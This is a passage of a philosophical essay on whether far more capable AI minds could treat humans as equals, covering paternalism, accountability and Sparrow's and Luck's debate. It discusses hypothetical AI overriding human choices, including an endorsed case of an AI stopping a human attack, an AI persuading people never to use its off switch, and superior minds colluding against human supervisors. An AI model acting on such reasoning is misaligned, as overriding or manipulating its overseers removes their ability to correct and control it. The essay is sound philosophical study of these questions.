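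Gentzel's reply would be stronger if competence meant a fixed set of abilities, such as understanding in broad terms what one is choosing and being able to change one's mind for a reason. The woman would keep these abilities, and so her authority to make her own decisions, however complicated society became. But a fixed standard would not protect her from harmful choices, such as signing a contract she could not understand and losing her house.

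She therefore also needs a claim to help from those who made life so complicated. If a library replaces its ramp with a staircase and a man in a wheelchair can no longer get in, the librarians should put the ramp back or find him another way in. His exclusion doesn't show that he needs a guardian to choose his books. Similarly, the minds could provide an adviser that reduced each contract to a page of plain language, so that a decision that had required 150 would require only 90 and she could make it herself.

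Wikler asked whether anyone could have a natural right to live in a society simple enough for them to manage. Such a right would be very strong, since it might have let a few people forbid everyone else to build cities. A right to reasonable help is more modest, and far more capable minds could hardly claim to be unable to provide it. Humans who claimed this right would have to admit that people with intellectual disabilities already have the same right to help from them.

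Jefferson and colleagues suggest instead making enhancement widely available so that people can keep up. Raising the woman's score from 100 to 150 would restore her competence until the demands rose again. But if she had to alter her brain repeatedly to keep control of her own life, her liberty would be much less secure than it is now.

Sometimes help would not be enough, and someone would have to decide for her. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* questions the legal tradition of treating competence as all-or-nothing and argues that limited guardianship can give people more freedom without removing the protection they need. A mind that followed this model might handle the woman's contracts but leave her to choose her friends, her work and her religion. She would be a ward only for some purposes, as most of us are when we need a prescription to buy certain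 drugs.

Any more extensive guardianship would be worse for a human adult than childhood is for a child, because she would lose authority over her life in the middle of her own plans and never get it back, whereas a child gains it after some years. McDonough and Taylor (2021), in *Disabling Intervention*, criticise the usual justifications of paternalism in education for presuming that learners can develop the rationality and autonomy considered normal for adults. Those justifications leave out students whom schools label as intellectually disabled, and in a world of superior minds they would leave out all of us.

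### Believing that humans are less capable and equal

Humans may have a good claim to run their own lives even in a society too complicated for them. A far more capable mind might still be unable to honour this claim consistently. It would have to believe we were its equals while knowing how much less capable we were, let us make mistakes it foresaw, and answer to us for decisions we might not understand.

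People can already believe that someone is less capable than they are and still regard that person as an equal. A professor whose adult brother has an intellectual disability may know how much less he understands than she does, and still be certain that he counts for as much as she does. These beliefs conflict only if moral status must rise with capacity, which is the claim in dispute. A far more capable mind that regarded humans as equals would show it by demanding as strong a justification for sacrificing a human as for sacrificing another superior mind.

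The accounts of equality differ in whether they give the mind a reason to regard us as equals. A range property shows only that the mind could consistently do so, since it could just as well choose a range that excluded us. Accountability gives it a reason, since we too can answer for what we do. The Interests Model gives a simpler reason, that we can feel. But this is equally a reason to regard mice as equals, so it could not reassure anyone who hoped to be more to the mind than mice are to us. Opacity respect is more about how the mind acts than what it believes.

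Robert Sparrow is more pessimistic. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he writes that "we cannot have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence". His argument is mainly about power. Even a friendly AI could interfere in our lives whenever it liked, and we could not stop it, so he compares us to pets with a kind owner. Power does not confer a higher moral status, but a mind that sincerely believed we were its equals could still have that power over us.

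### Leaving people to make mistakes

Good doctors accept that a competent patient may refuse an operation even when they are sure she will regret it. A superior mind could likewise believe that a person is choosing wrongly and that the choice is still hers. But it would be in this position all the time, and the reasons that usually persuade people to leave one another alone might not persuade it.

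One reason not to treat people as wards is that they tend to be the best judges of their own interests. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill, one utilitarian and one based on the absolute value of free choice. He points out that utilitarian arguments can establish only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban. That presumption is weaker when the one interfering can see the future clearly.

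Suppose a woman makes 100 important decisions in her life and gets 30 of them wrong. Each mistake lowers her well-being by 10 units. She also loses 4 units whenever someone overrules her, because she wants to live by her own choices. A guardian who never made mistakes himself, but could not tell in advance which decisions she would get wrong, would have to make all 100 for her. She would gain 300 units and lose 400, so he should leave her alone. A superior mind could pick out the 30 mistakes and overrule only those, so she would gain 300 units and lose only 120.

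The woman might object that she would no longer be in charge of the other 70 decisions either, since they would stand only because the mind had approved them. If she lost 4 units on every decision, the total loss would be 400 again. Sparrow supports this objection with the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory, on which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, whether or not he uses it. But on this theory, the mind's power makes her unfree even when it leaves her alone. She would already have lost the 400 units, so the mind might as well prevent the mistakes.

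Mill's other argument, that choosing for oneself has value even when one chooses badly, gives the mind a better reason for restraint. Dworkin notes that even this argument allows some paternalism. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. A superior mind might extend this exception much further, for example by forbidding a man to ride a motorcycle because an accident would deprive him of forty years of choices.

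Ignorance is a further difficulty. Mill would let us seize someone who is about to cross a bridge he does not know is unsafe, if there is no time to warn him. *Weak Paternalism* describes such a person as acting without full and free consent. A superior mind would always know something important that we do not, so it could treat nearly everything we do as crossing an unsafe bridge. But it would usually have time to warn us. If it told a woman that her business would fail, and she knew that its forecasts were nearly always right, she would know enough to decide whether to go ahead, even if she did not understand how it made the forecast.

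Opacity respect gives the mind a direct reason to leave the decision to her, because overruling her would mean acting on a low assessment of her abilities as an agent. Accountability gives it another, since it entitles her to be reasoned with and not manipulated. The mind could offer her arguments, but it might be able to talk her into almost anything by choosing which true facts to mention, so it would also have to tell her the facts that favoured the other choice. Equal consideration of interests is not enough by itself, because a mind that counted the woman's well-being as much as its own could still overrule her 30 times, unless it followed DeGrazia in adding a principle of respect for autonomy.

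### Answering to people who may not understand

Sparrow argues that power is compatible with other people's freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that the powerful must justify what they do in terms that those affected can accept, and must stop if they fail to convince them. If a government won't stop, people can overthrow it as a last resort. Sparrow doubts that we could overthrow a superintelligence, and concludes that we would live at its mercy however kind it was.

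Humans could ask a superior mind for its reasons even if they could not follow all of them. Jurors who know no medicine decide whether a surgeon was negligent, with help from experts called by both sides. Humans could likewise ask one superior mind to criticise another's plans, although the two might collude. A mind could also promise results that anyone can check, such as keeping a river from flooding a town for ten years. But supervision gets harder as the gap in ability grows. Jefferson and colleagues make this point about cognitively enhanced politicians, since voters would still have to watch them for corruption and that task is likely to be cognitively demanding.

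Being answerable also means accepting a refusal. An engineer who works for a town may be certain that the council is wrong to reject her flood barrier. She can say so at every meeting, but she does not build it secretly, because she thinks the decision belongs to the town. A superior mind could likewise regard our decisions as ours to make, even when it was sure that we had failed to understand its argument.

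The strongest reason for a far more capable mind to treat humans as equals is accountability. If the mind expects humans to explain themselves and keep their promises, it already treats them as beings to whom one can owe an explanation. This reason would disappear if humans could follow none of the mind's own explanations. Opacity respect helps a little, since it would stop the mind from dismissing an objection merely because the person who made it reasons badly. The Interests Model does not help, because a decision can give everyone's interests the right weight even if no one explains it.

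The case for an AI obeying humans is weakest when our mistakes would harm others. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow with a story in which future humans, corrupted by luxury, decide to attack any alien civilisation that has or might soon have a super-intelligent AI. Their own AI stops them. Luck prefers this to a future in which the AI could never act against human interests, and concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to stop us for the right reasons. He is surely right that the AI should prevent the attack. But equals may also stop one another from committing murder, so the story does not show that the AI may choose our jobs and medicines for us.

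Luck also compares the AI with parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus thinks parents should keep some power over their children that the children cannot control, because close and adequate care would be impossible without it. Luck admits that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he does not claim that humans are too immature to govern themselves. His main comparison is with God. If Sparrow is right, Luck says, we should hope that God does not exist, since God too could interfere in our lives and we could do nothing about it. Many believers are content to depend on God, but few think they are God's equals. The comparison suggests that people could live happily as wards, which is different from living as equals.

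A mind that wanted to be answerable in Sparrow's sense would have to give up some of its power. Its designers might try to limit its power for it by making it incapable of wanting to act against us. Sparrow questions whether such a mind would be an agent. Luck answers that a decent person cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, and is no less an agent for that. Sparrow's better objection is that a mind with fixed motives would also have a fixed idea of our interests, and we might come to disagree with that idea.

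The mind could instead give humans an off switch that it could not disable. We would then decide for ourselves when it had gone wrong. But it could probably persuade us never to use the switch, so it would also have to refrain from trying. A powerful being could coherently restrain itself in this way because it regards others as its equals. Sparrow would reply that we would still depend on its continued restraint.
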